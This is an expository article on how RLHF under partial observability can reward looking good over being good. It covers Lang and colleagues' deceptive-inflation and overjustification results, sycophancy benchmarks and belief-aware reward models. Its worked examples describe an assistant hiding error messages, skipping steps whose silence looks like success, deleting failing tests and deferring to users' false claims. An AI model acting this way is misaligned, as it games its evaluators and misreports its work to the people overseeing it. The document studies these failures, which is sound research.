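# Formal models of deception and sycophancy from human feedback under partial observability

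## How human ratings train a model, and what is counted as sycophancy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its behaviour. People compare two samples of that behaviour and pick the one they prefer, and an algorithm then makes the model more likely to behave in the preferred way. Companies use RLHF, or a method derived from it, to turn a model that only continues text into a chat assistant that answers questions.

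Evaluators supply the judgments used in training. Some are paid to rate answers, and others are users rating the answers to their own requests. They seldom see everything that bears on how good the assistant's behaviour was. The assistant may have run commands they never looked at, stated facts they cannot check, or given advice whose results will only show later. Researchers call this partial observability, and several groups have derived mathematically from it that training will reward looking good over being good. One form this could take is sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's claim, view or self-image when the facts or sound judgment call for correction. Judging those derivations requires knowing the training procedure in some detail, and also knowing what people have measured as sycophancy, which is less settled.

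### From raw text to an assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of information but answers badly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version names George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties.

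The standard method for training a language model on human ratings dates from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The team hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers. It trained GPT-3 on these examples, using about 13,000 prompts, in a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. Using rankings for about 33,000 prompts, the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the model toward higher scores.

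In that last step, the model learns from a network's prediction of what a contractor would have liked, and no person looks at the answers. Even so, contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own contractors and researchers.

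Lambert describes preference training as one of three kinds of post-training that assistants now go through, alongside SFT and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. In most of the popular open preference datasets, another AI model chooses the better response, and nobody outside the companies knows the mix of human and machine judgments used to train the latest assistants. A theory about human evaluators therefore explains only part of how a current assistant's behavior develops.

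### The choice rule, and what training does with it

To learn values from choices one has to assume something about how the first produce the second. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry rule. If answer y is worth G(y) to the evaluator, the probability of their picking y over y′ is

P(y over y′) = σ( b · [G(y) − G(y′)] ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. The number b sets how sharply the evaluator's choices respond to a difference in value. If one answer's value is higher by 1, the evaluator picks it 73% of the time when b = 1 and 95% of the time when b = 3. If two answers are equally good, the evaluator picks each half the time.

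The literature uses β for three different quantities. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the sharpness of the evaluator's choices. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses it for optimization pressure, which is how hard training pushes toward high reward. Lambert uses it for the inverse, the penalty that holds training back. From here on, β means only optimization pressure, and b is the sharpness of the evaluator's choices.

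Fitting the reward model means finding scores r that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, training minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all comparisons. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score changes no predicted choice. A chosen answer is not necessarily correct, since it may only have been less wrong than the other.

The final step then seeks high reward, but with a penalty for leaving the base policy. A policy is the model's rule for choosing what to say, written as a probability distribution over answers, and the base policy is the model as it stood before this step. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and unchecked optimization exploits its errors. The objective is to maximize

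average reward − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy π has moved from the base policy. A large β makes moving cheap. This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Here x is the prompt and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranged, the objective equals a constant minus 1/β times the divergence between π and the distribution on the right. A divergence is never below zero and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals that distribution.

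Suppose a user states something false, and the base policy agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. Suppose also that agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the odds of agreeing by e (about 2.7), which raises the rate of agreement to 54%. At β = 2, the rate reaches 76%. If the base policy agreed only 1% of the time, β = 2 would raise the rate to 7%. Real algorithms only approximate this solution, but they also reweight the answers the base policy already gives.

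Best-of-N selection is a cruder way to use a reward model. It draws N answers from the base policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score, so N replaces β in setting how far the answers shift from the base policy. If every agreeing answer in the example outscored every correcting one, best-of-4 would return a correction only when all four draws were corrections, and agreement would again come to 76%. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the comparisons to adjust the model's own probabilities, without a separate reward model, until the reward implied by the formula above accounts for the evaluators' choices.

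### When evaluators see everything, and when they do not

Lang and colleagues start from a 2023 result of Skalse and colleagues, which shows that these problems need not arise with an ideal evaluator. In this setting, the model's behaviour is a sequence of states of the world, such as the state of a computer after each command. The true return G of a sequence is the sum of the values the evaluator places on its states, possibly with later states discounted, and J(π) is the average return of policy π. If evaluators see whole sequences and choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, their choice probabilities determine G up to an added constant. This is because the sigmoid gives a different probability for each input, so with b = 1 a preference of 73% can only mean a difference of 1 in return. Once all the differences are known, setting the return of any one sequence to zero determines the rest. Adding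 a constant to every return doesn't change how policies compare, so the choice probabilities also determine which policy is best.

The result assumes unlimited comparisons, a known b, and evaluators whose only mistakes are the random ones that the rule allows. If b is unknown, the comparisons still determine the return up to its scale, so the best policy stays the same, but a given β may have a stronger or weaker effect. Real evaluators also make other kinds of mistakes. The benchmark is still useful because it shows that comparisons can recover the return despite random mistakes. If an evaluator picks the worse of two answers 27% of the time, enough comparisons will reveal exactly how much better the other answer is. Problems arise when evaluators judge something other than the return.

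OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a joint project with DeepMind, reported one of the first large demonstrations of learning from human feedback. Evaluators watched pairs of short video clips and picked the clip closer to the goal. About 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of one person's time, taught a simulated body to do a backflip. In another task, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, and evaluators rewarded this because it looked like a grasp on video.

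The evaluators were comparing the observed return, G_obs, which is how good behaviour looks given what they see and what they believe about the rest. The argument for the ideal evaluator still holds with G_obs in place of G, so training now finds the policy with the highest average observed return, J_obs. Lang and colleagues prove that if such a policy falls short of the best true return, it must deceive the evaluator, give up some true return to impress them, or both. OpenAI fixed the robot's behaviour by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth, because collecting more comparisons of the old video would not have helped.

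An evaluator with a false belief is in much the same position as the one watching that video, because an answer that confirms the belief looks correct to them. But an evaluator who could see the error may also reward the answer simply because they enjoy being agreed with. The two cases call for different remedies, since better information helps with the first and may do little for the second.

### What the tests measure

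In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters powerful people to get something from them, and the dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) all mention insincerity or gain. Nobody can observe a language model's motive, so tests look at behaviour instead, and different tests look at rather different behaviours.

Deference is a shift in the answer toward a claim in the prompt. To measure it, the tester asks a question plainly, asks it again adding that the user believes a particular wrong answer, and counts how often the model shifts toward that answer. BrokenMath, a theorem-proving test, puts a false premise in the problem and checks whether the model accepts it. Capitulation is when the model drops an answer it has already given because the user objects. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the capitulation test SycEval, cites an earlier finding that asking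 only "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. SycEval uses scripted rebuttals of four strengths, while SYCON-Bench counts the rounds of pushback before the model concedes.

Other tests use questions without a checkable answer. In some, users describe themselves, for example by occupation or politics, and the tester checks whether the model's opinions match the description. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, object that such tests may confuse sycophancy with personalization. They also found that none of the tests they reviewed asked people whether an answer seemed sycophantic, and they suggest "agreeableness bias" as a more honest name for what the tests detect. The last group of tests concerns flattery and validation. One of them, ELEPHANT, draws partly on Reddit posts whose writers ask whether they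 were in the wrong, and scores answers for emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes this quieter affirmation from open praise of users or their work.

These behaviours do not rise and fall together. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that SycEval ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT ranks it as the least. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) studied agreement and praise inside models and concluded that they are not a single behaviour. A prediction of "more sycophancy" therefore can't be tested until it specifies which behaviour will increase. The evidence is also uneven. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with open agreement with a checkable error and 12 with open praise of the user's abilities or work.

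The same team surveyed 106 experts. About 94% called sycophancy a significant problem, but individual experts agreed poorly on which behaviours qualify (a reliability of 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement). They rated abandoning a correct answer under pushback as the most clearly sycophantic behaviour. Most (89%) also agreed that RLHF or preference learning is the primary cause. Their agreement does not test this hypothesis, which the formal models are meant to make precise.

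### Why agreement is not enough

Users are often right, and a model should agree with them when they are. Shapira and colleagues therefore measure sycophancy as the average rate of agreement on prompts where the user's stated or implied view is false. This works for factual questions, but advice and moral questions require a judgment about what the situation called for. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) first labels the user's claim (valid, refuted, contested, and so on), then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It counts a failure only when the model leaves unchallenged a claim that warranted correction. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions: the user gives a cue, the answer shifts toward it, and the shift damages the answer's grounding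 in evidence. The third condition excludes cases where the model changes its answer because the user supplied a good argument, which meet only the first two.

A subtler confusion is to mistake a courteous tone for sycophancy. A model can disagree courteously by telling a user that it understands why they like a poem but that the poem has important flaws. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took Reddit comments that told the poster they were in the wrong and had a language model rewrite them. The rewrites were meant to sound more receptive while keeping the verdict. They kept it in 98% of cases, but their scores for social sycophancy still rose sharply. Such scores therefore partly measure courtesy, and an evaluator who rewards courtesy is not making a mistake.

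A deeper dispute is whether deference on facts has anything to do with pleasing people. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added false claims to multiple-choice questions and varied the source of the claims. Four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed false claims from the user, but they followed the same claims far more often when an apparently credible outside source made them. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference. One reading of these results is that the models treat the user's word as evidence and give it too much weight.

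The private-grader result is evidence against flattery aimed at the person in the conversation. It is weaker evidence against the training explanation, since a habit instilled by reward may persist when the user is absent. The influence of outside sources is harder for the training explanation to account for, because a reward for agreeing with users would not by itself produce it. The experiment also shows that a low rate of adopting users' suggestions is not enough to conclude that a model is less sycophantic. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also followed credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98%. Half of the suggestions in that comparison were correct, so adopting fewer of them was not necessarily better.

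Any formal model of sycophancy can therefore be examined for the form and the size of the effect it predicts. The form includes which of these behaviours appear, with which users and prompts, and at which stage of training. If evaluators reward agreement because they cannot spot the error, deference should concentrate on errors that evaluators share or cannot check. If they just like agreement, deference should also appear on easy questions. A theorem predicting only that agreement will rise is correct whether it rises from 30% to 31% or to 76%. Calculating the size of the rise from the policy formula requires measuring the base policy's behaviour, the spread of rewards and β on an actual assistant.

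## An evaluator who sees only the log: deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues model an assistant that installs software on someone's computer while an evaluator reads the log. The assistant can add `2>/dev/null` to a command, which discards the command's error messages. If the log contains no errors, the assistant may have attempted nothing, or an installation may have failed with its error messages hidden. The evaluator has to guess which happened, and the assistant is trained on that guess.

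### From a log to a rating

Behaviour is again a sequence s of states, here of the computer, and each state produces an observation, which is a line in the log or the absence of one. The assistant has access to the full state. The evaluator gets only the observations O(s), knows that they are incomplete, and still cares about what really happened. On reading a log, they form a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which gives a probability to each sequence s′ that could lie behind it. They may reach this belief by careful inference or by prejudice, since the results require only that the probabilities add up to one. They then value the behaviour at its expected return under the belief:

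G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all sequences s′.

The evaluator chooses between two logs by the Bradley–Terry rule, with G_obs in place of G. As with the ideal evaluator described earlier, the log-odds of the choices reveal every difference in return, but the return is now G_obs. Ordinary RLHF treats G_obs as the true return, because it interprets the choices as if the evaluator had seen the full sequences. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy with the highest J_obs. Lang and colleagues argue that DPO has the same result, because it fits an implicit reward to the same choices.

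In a blog post about the paper, Lang and colleagues rewrite J(π) and J_obs(π) as weighted averages of the same returns. J(π) weights the return of each sequence by how often that sequence happens under policy π. J_obs(π) weights it by the average probability the evaluator gives to that sequence having happened. A policy can therefore raise J_obs either by producing high-return sequences or by making the evaluator believe they happened.

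### The two failures

For any sequence, the evaluator's estimate can be too high or too low:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) is the overestimation error.
E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)) is the underestimation error.

Averaging over the sequences that a policy produces gives E⁺(π) and E⁻(π). Lang and colleagues define both failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, which they choose to be the one with the highest true return.

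A policy π shows deceptive inflation if E⁺(π) > E⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). This means the evaluator overestimates π more than the reference policy π_ref and also scores it higher. In Filan's (2024) interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the paper's authors, gives the childhood example of a boy who is told to clean the house and sweeps the dirt under the couch.

A policy π shows overjustification relative to a reference policy π_ref if E⁻(π) < E⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). This means that the evaluator underestimates π less than π_ref, but π is truly worse. The paper's example is a PhD student who meets with an advisor for one hour a week. Fifteen minutes would be enough to explain last week's work, but the student spends the whole hour on it and leaves no time to plan the next steps. The advisor learns more about the student's work, but the outcome is worse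 for the advisor. The name comes from psychology, where the overjustification effect is a loss of interest in a task once an outside reward becomes the motive.

### Why at least one of them must occur

Let π* be a policy with the highest true return J, and let π_obs be the policy that RLHF selects. Suppose that π_obs does not maximize J and that π* does not maximize J_obs. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to π* (the paper's Theorem 4.5, which is the exact form of the result mentioned earlier).

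The proof takes a few lines. For any one sequence, at least one of the two errors is zero, and the other is the size of the evaluator's mistake. Hence E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s) in every case. Averaging over a policy's sequences gives

E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Call the right-hand side the gap between how good the policy looks and how good it is. Writing this equation once for π_obs and once for π*, and subtracting, gives

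[E⁺(π_obs) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π_obs)] = [J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π_obs)].

Both brackets on the right are positive, because π_obs looks better than π* but is worse. At least one bracket on the left must therefore be positive. If overestimation rose, π_obs exhibits deceptive inflation, since its J_obs is also higher. If underestimation fell, π_obs exhibits overjustification, since its J is also lower.

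In the same equation, the last bracket is the true return lost and the one before it is positive, so the gap must grow by more than the loss. (If π* also looked best, the growth would equal the loss.) Therefore, if the evaluator's average estimate of each policy is within ε of the truth, training can lower true return by at most 2ε. This bound does not give the loss itself, which may be tiny while the gap is large.

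The equation is more useful than the theorem for testing the theory. Nobody has the best possible assistant to compare with, so experimenters compare a trained model with the same model before training, and RLHF may well have improved it. The theorem doesn't cover that comparison, but the equation holds for any two policies. A rise in ratings is the sum of real improvement, added overestimation and reduced underestimation. Lang and colleagues' blog post applies this to answers that are either right or wrong, where E⁺ is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted and E⁻ the share that are right but rejected. If training raises approval without changing how many answers are right, evaluators must be accepting more of the wrong ones, rejecting fewer of the right ones, or both.

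You can't diagnose either failure from a single policy. The paper's appendix gives a small example where the truly best action looks better than it is, and another where a bad action, chosen because of how it looks, is still better than it looks.

### Hiding installation errors

In the first worked example, the assistant must install Nvidia drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on its graphics chips. Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1, and installing CUDA earns 10. A failed CUDA installation reduces the reward by 5 if the log shows the error and by 5 + r if the assistant suppressed it, where r is how much the evaluator dislikes concealment. The CUDA installation succeeds with probability p, and success produces the same log message whether or not the assistant suppresses errors.

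The most important log reports only the drivers. The assistant produces this log if it stops after the drivers, for a return of 1, or if it tries CUDA, fails and hides the error, for a return of −4 − r. Let h be the evaluator's suspicion, the probability they give to the hidden failure when they see this log. They value the log at its expected return, 1 − h(5 + r).

Hiding errors and logging them differ only when the installation fails. With normal logging, the evaluator then sees the error and counts a return of −4. With the error suppressed, they see the ambiguous log. Hiding therefore looks better when

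1 − h(5 + r) > −4, that is, when h < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, so the evaluator must be more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure before training stops rewarding concealment. With r = 5, meaning the evaluator minds concealment more, the threshold drops to 1/2. The threshold does not depend on the success rate p, because p affects how often hiding makes a difference, not whether it helps or hurts.

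Suppose p = 0.5, r = 1 and h = 0.5. Normal logging has a true return of 3.5, which the evaluator estimates correctly. Hiding has a true return of 3, but the evaluator estimates it at 4.5. RLHF therefore selects hiding, which raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5 and lowers the true return by 0.5.

More suspicion fixes this case but not every case. If p is below 1/3, the assistant should stop after the drivers and not attempt CUDA. Stopping always produces the ambiguous log. A hidden attempt produces the same log when it fails and a success message when it works, so at any level of suspicion it looks better to the evaluator than stopping. No value of h therefore leads RLHF to the right policy. Training selects the hidden attempt below the threshold and, above it, a visible attempt that will probably fail, because a visible error at least rules out a hidden one. Lang and colleagues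 call this "quintessential overjustification behavior".

### Verbose logging

In the second example, the assistant installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal logging now prints only errors, so a successful NumPy installation is silent. A verbose option prints a long confirmation that the evaluator would rather not read. The reward for installing Python is the same whatever follows, so the sums omit it. Installing NumPy successfully gives a reward of 5, or 5 − r with the verbose output, and a failed attempt gives a reward of −1.

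Silence about NumPy means either a quiet success or no attempt. Let t be the evaluator's trust, the probability they give to the quiet success. Skipping NumPy then looks to be worth 5t. Verbose installation looks to be worth what it is worth, p(5 − r) − (1 − p), or p(6 − r) − 1. RLHF chooses skipping over verbose logging when

t > [p(6 − r) − 1] / 5,

which is 0.3 for p = 0.5 and r = 1. It never chooses normal logging, although that is the best policy at these values. Skipping earns the same silent log without the risk of a visible error.

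The table gives both examples at r = 1, in four settings that the paper also simulated. Each pair of numbers is the true return followed by the observed return.

| Setting | Truly best choice | True / observed | Choice after RLHF | True / observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5, h = 0.5 | Install, normal logging | 3.5 / 3.5 | Install, errors hidden | 3 / 4.5 |
| CUDA, p = 0.1, h = 0.9 | Stop after drivers | 1 / −4.4 | Install, normal logging | −2.5 / −2.5 |
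| NumPy, p = 0.5, t = 0.9 | Install, normal logging | 2 / 1.75 | Skip NumPy | 0 / 4.5 |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, t = 0.1 | Install, normal logging | 2 / −0.25 | Install, verbose logging | 1.5 / 1.5 |

In the NumPy example, a trusting evaluator loses 2 and a distrustful one loses 0.5, so distrust is the smaller mistake. In the CUDA example with p = 0.1, a distrustful evaluator loses 3.5.

Lang and colleagues checked the thresholds by training a reward model on the exact choice probabilities of a simulated evaluator and computing the best policy for the learned rewards. They repeated this over a grid of penalties and beliefs, with p fixed at 0.5. In the CUDA example, the learned behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, it matched the formula in all but four settings, where the assistant chose verbose logging although the formula predicts skipping.

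A likely reason for the four misses is that the reward model gave each state one score and added the scores up. According to a footnote in the blog post, such sums may be unable to represent G_obs. They can in the CUDA example but not in the NumPy example. There, the benefit of the doubt the evaluator gives a silent log has to be included in the score for the state "Python installed", so it also counts when NumPy visibly fails. The best compromise undervalues skipping, which matches the direction of the misses. The simulations confirm the algebra but provide no evidence about people, because the evaluator in them is a formula.

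### What the result depends on

The proof that RLHF learns G_obs assumes that the same behaviour always produces the same log. If the log were partly random, RLHF would be trained on choice frequencies averaged over several logs. The log-odds of an average differ from the average of the log-odds, so RLHF would learn something close to G_obs but not equal to it. The second half of the argument would still hold, because any policy that looks better than the reference but is worse must show deceptive inflation or overjustification, however it was trained.

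Unlimited data and the Bradley–Terry rule are generous assumptions. With limited data, the reward model makes errors that training also exploits, which adds losses unrelated to the evaluator's beliefs. A more realistic model of how people choose would not necessarily help. The appendix gives a case with three actions in which two outcomes look identical and no pattern of answers to the comparisons, rational or not, leads RLHF to the best policy.

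The assumption of full optimization matters more for the size of the effect. In the examples, the assistant always hides errors on one side of the threshold and never on the other, but real training keeps the model near its base policy. In the first row of the table, hiding looks better by 1. Suppose the base policy hid errors in 10% of runs and otherwise logged them. By the formula for penalized training, the rate would rise to 23% at β = 1 and to 94% at β = 5. If the base policy hid errors in only 0.1% of runs, the rate at β = 5 would be 13%. The theorem includes neither the base rate nor β, so it can't be used to predict how often a trained assistant misbehaves.

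Relaxing the assumption of a fixed belief can remove the problem. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs = J if the evaluator knows the policy they are judging and reasons ideally about it. Individual logs may still mislead such an evaluator, but the errors cancel because the evaluator's beliefs, averaged over all the logs the policy produces, match what the policy really does. The evaluator could even calculate the policy's average return without a log. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The evaluator would need to know each new policy as training produced it, but in practice evaluators rate samples before training has finished, and one reward model then scores everything that follows.

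In a middle case, the evaluator occasionally revises their beliefs to fit the assistant's current conduct. Filan described this as an equilibrium problem in which an evaluator who expects honesty will get deception, one who expects deception will get overjustification, and the evaluator's beliefs have to settle where they produce an assistant that behaves as expected. Emmons replied that the team had thought about choosing the evaluator's beliefs strategically but had not analysed how training would reach such an equilibrium.

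In the terminal example where the assistant hides CUDA errors, every silent log conceals a failure, so an accurate evaluator raises h to 1 and training switches to normal logging. Silent logs then stop appearing, so the evaluator sees nothing that contradicts its suspicion. In the example where the assistant skips NumPy, an accurate evaluator lowers t to 0 and training switches to verbose logging, where it stays for the same reason. Deceptive inflation disappears in both examples, leaving the best policy when CUDA is worth attempting and overjustification otherwise. Emmons agreed with Filan that overjustification can be seen as a tax on caution. But if the evaluator becomes less suspicious after a long run of honest logs, training brings the hidden errors back.

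The analysis so far assumes that the algorithm has no information about what the evaluator sees. An algorithm that modelled the evaluator's beliefs could do better in some cases but not all.

### Agreement as a special case

Neither example involves sycophancy. In a chat, the evaluator can read the whole answer, and Emmons told Filan that the theory is aimed at future assistants that browse and write code out of the user's sight. According to the blog post, an evaluator may misjudge because of too little expertise, too little time or incomplete observations, and the paper covers only the last.

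A "state" in the model can include anything the evaluator cares about, such as whether a user's claim is true. Suppose the claim is false, but the evaluator thinks it is 80% likely to be true, and a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Agreeing with the user is actually worth 0 and correcting them is worth 1, but the evaluator estimates these values at 0.8 and 0.2. RLHF therefore selects agreement, and overestimation rises from 0 to 0.8.

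Under this model, whether the assistant defers to a user depends on the evaluator's beliefs, not the user's. A paid rater who knows the subject should train the assistant to correct users, while one who takes the user's word should train it to defer. If raters wrongly distrusted users, training would produce an assistant that contradicts users who are right. The model would not explain deference on errors that evaluators easily spot.

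The example also shows that the definition of overjustification is loose. The evaluator underestimated the correction by 0.8. After training, the assistant no longer gives the correction, so E⁻ falls to 0 while J falls by 1. Agreement therefore counts as overjustification as well as deceptive inflation, even though the assistant has justified nothing. The same happens when the assistant skips NumPy under a trusting evaluator, a case the paper marks as both failures. An experimenter who found that evaluators rejected fewer correct answers after training would need to check that the assistant still gave as many correct answers.

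### Whether this is deception

In ordinary use, deception requires someone who means to mislead. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier research on ape language, defines deception as one agent's attempt to mislead another with untrue information. An assistant that discards an error message has supplied no untrue information, and the formal model does not require it to be trying to mislead anyone.

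Lang and colleagues take their usage from a 2024 survey by Park and colleagues, who define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. In deceptive inflation, the rise in overestimation corresponds to the false beliefs and the rise in J_obs to the other pursuit. A rival definition, from *Honesty Is the Best Policy* by Ward and colleagues (2023), does require intent and so excludes accidental misleading, but the intent need not be human-like. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains that an agent intends an outcome in this sense if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, so the agent would have no reason to prefer that policy if the outcome were certain to happen anyway.

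Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that Park's definition is useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a system behaved as it did. Shkolnikov imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, which looks like deceit even though the two tosses are independent. It would be better evidence of deception if the system favored the false report more strongly when there was more to gain from misleading someone.

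The authors concede that the assistant may not wish to cause a false belief, but reply that the result for the evaluator is the same. Emmons told Filan that the team wanted a definition that ignores the assistant's inner workings and covers behaviour learned by trial and error. A comment on *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* makes a similar point about the robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object: misleading behaviour matters if training consistently produces it, even if the system is unaware of it.

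Error-hiding in the CUDA example is unlike the coins. Training selects the suffix because of its effect on the evaluator's estimate, and drops it once h passes 5/6. The training process therefore has the sensitivity to advantage that Shkolnikov asks for. The model leaves open whether the trained assistant has it too, and would stop hiding errors from someone who could see them anyway.

Filan objected less to the word than to the definition, which makes deception depend on how badly the evaluator reasons. If a robot opens the refrigerator and its owner concludes that it has cleaned the whole house, the robot has inflated the owner's estimate. Emmons answered that there was no reason to expect training to select for such an accident unless it improved the ratings. Filan also pointed out that if the truly best policy happened to keep people very well informed, an ordinary policy would count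 as deceptive merely for informing them less. Emmons said the team had considered letting users of the definition pick their own reference policy but dropped the idea because the choice changed the meaning too much. In the example of skipping NumPy, the term applies even though the assistant does nothing and the evaluator is merely generous. "Deceptive inflation" works best as a technical name for what training did to the evaluator's estimates, and finding it is not evidence about motives.

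### Whether assistants overjustify

Padding is the obvious candidate for overjustification in a real assistant. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) wrote 304 prompts that need only a very short reply, such as a question about a capital city or a request for a one-line command, along with the shortest sufficient answer to each. They then counted the extra characters that 76 assistants produced. People prefer brevity on such prompts, so the extra text is a fair stand-in for a loss of true return. The median excess varied about tenfold between assistants, so whatever causes it does not affect them all equally.

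That meets half of the definition. The other half requires the extra text to correct an evaluator who would otherwise have underrated a good answer, and the benchmark measured length but not how good the answers seemed to anyone. Few evaluators would doubt a correct one-word answer about a capital city, so padding there looks more like a general habit, or the result of a preference for length in whoever supplied the feedback.

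There is good evidence of a preference for longer answers. In a 2023 study by Shen and colleagues, cited by Borisov and colleagues, reward models learned to score longer answers higher even when the extra text did not help. *AudioJudge* (2025) found the same bias in AI models that judge speech. When two spoken answers had been rated equally good, every model tested tended to favor the longer one. Because the answers were tied in quality, this looks like a preference for length itself, which should be grouped with a taste for agreement rather than with the effects of partial observability.

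Other results that Borisov and colleagues review point toward inflation. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that wordy answers were often less accurate than concise ones and tended to accompany signs of uncertainty. This fits inflation better than overjustification, which would add words to good work that the evaluator might miss. Chiang and Lee (2024) gave models questions whose answers were already in the prompt. Models trained with RLHF wrote out needless calculations, which often introduced errors, and GPT-4 as a judge preferred the long answer even when it was wrong and the short one was right. If people judge similarly, they overestimate the long answers. The result closest to real justification comes from Hu and colleagues (2024), who concluded that longer answers win comparisons mainly because they carry more information, but their judges were also language models.

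To test this directly, researchers could show evaluators correct answers with and without the supporting detail and ask how likely each is to be right. They could then ask people who already trust the answer which version serves them better. If overjustification is occurring, evaluators should rate the detailed version as more likely to be right, while people who already trust the answer should say the version without the detail serves them better. Studies of padding measure length, accuracy or preference, and none of these distinguishes a reassured evaluator from one who simply likes long answers. On the narrower question of whether training makes people reject fewer correct answers, Lang and colleagues note that an experiment with time-limited human judges did not show such a drop, but they expect one would appear with more models and a broader set of tasks.

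## Correcting for what the evaluator cannot see

In the terminal examples, ordinary RLHF goes wrong because it does not account for what the evaluator believed the assistant had done. An algorithm given those beliefs could apply each judgment to the believed behaviour instead of the actual one. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate this with the simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. If the evaluator approves while believing that the hand is holding the object, an algorithm given that belief can treat the approval as evidence that they like grasping, and training can then reward real grasps.

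Training a belief-aware reward model takes only a small change to the usual procedure. For each of the two logs in a comparison, the model scores every behaviour that the evaluator thinks might have produced the log, not just the actual one, and averages the scores using the evaluator's probabilities. It then predicts the evaluator's choice from the two averages. The algorithm requires information about what the evaluator saw and what they concluded from it, as well as b, the sharpness of their choices. Even with this information, it may be unable to recover the evaluator's values.

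### Two outcomes that always look alike

Suppose a coding assistant's evaluator sees only whether the tests pass. They may pass because the code works, which is worth 10 to the evaluator, or because the assistant deleted the tests that failed, which is worth −10. When the tests pass, the evaluator thinks the code is 80% likely to work, so a pass looks worth 0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · (−10) = 6. A failed test has only one explanation and is worth 0.

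The evaluator's choices reveal that a pass looks better than a failure by 6. An algorithm that knows about the 80% can therefore write

0.8 · w + 0.2 · d = 6,

where w is the value of working code and d the value of deleted tests. The true values satisfy this equation, but so do w = 5 and d = 10, and training on those values would produce an assistant that deletes tests. More comparisons can't help, because the evaluator never sees the two outcomes apart. Adding 1 to w and subtracting 4 from d leaves the average as it was, so any multiple of that change fits the choices equally well.

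Lang and colleagues call the set of all such changes the ambiguity. By their Theorem 5.2, a return function G̃ predicts the same choices as the true return G exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ belongs to the ambiguity. To belong, G′ must average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every log they could see. It must also be a sum of values attached to individual states, because the model assumes that the evaluator's own values have this form. The proof applies the argument about the ideal evaluator to expected returns: two return functions that predict the same choices can differ in those expectations only by a constant.

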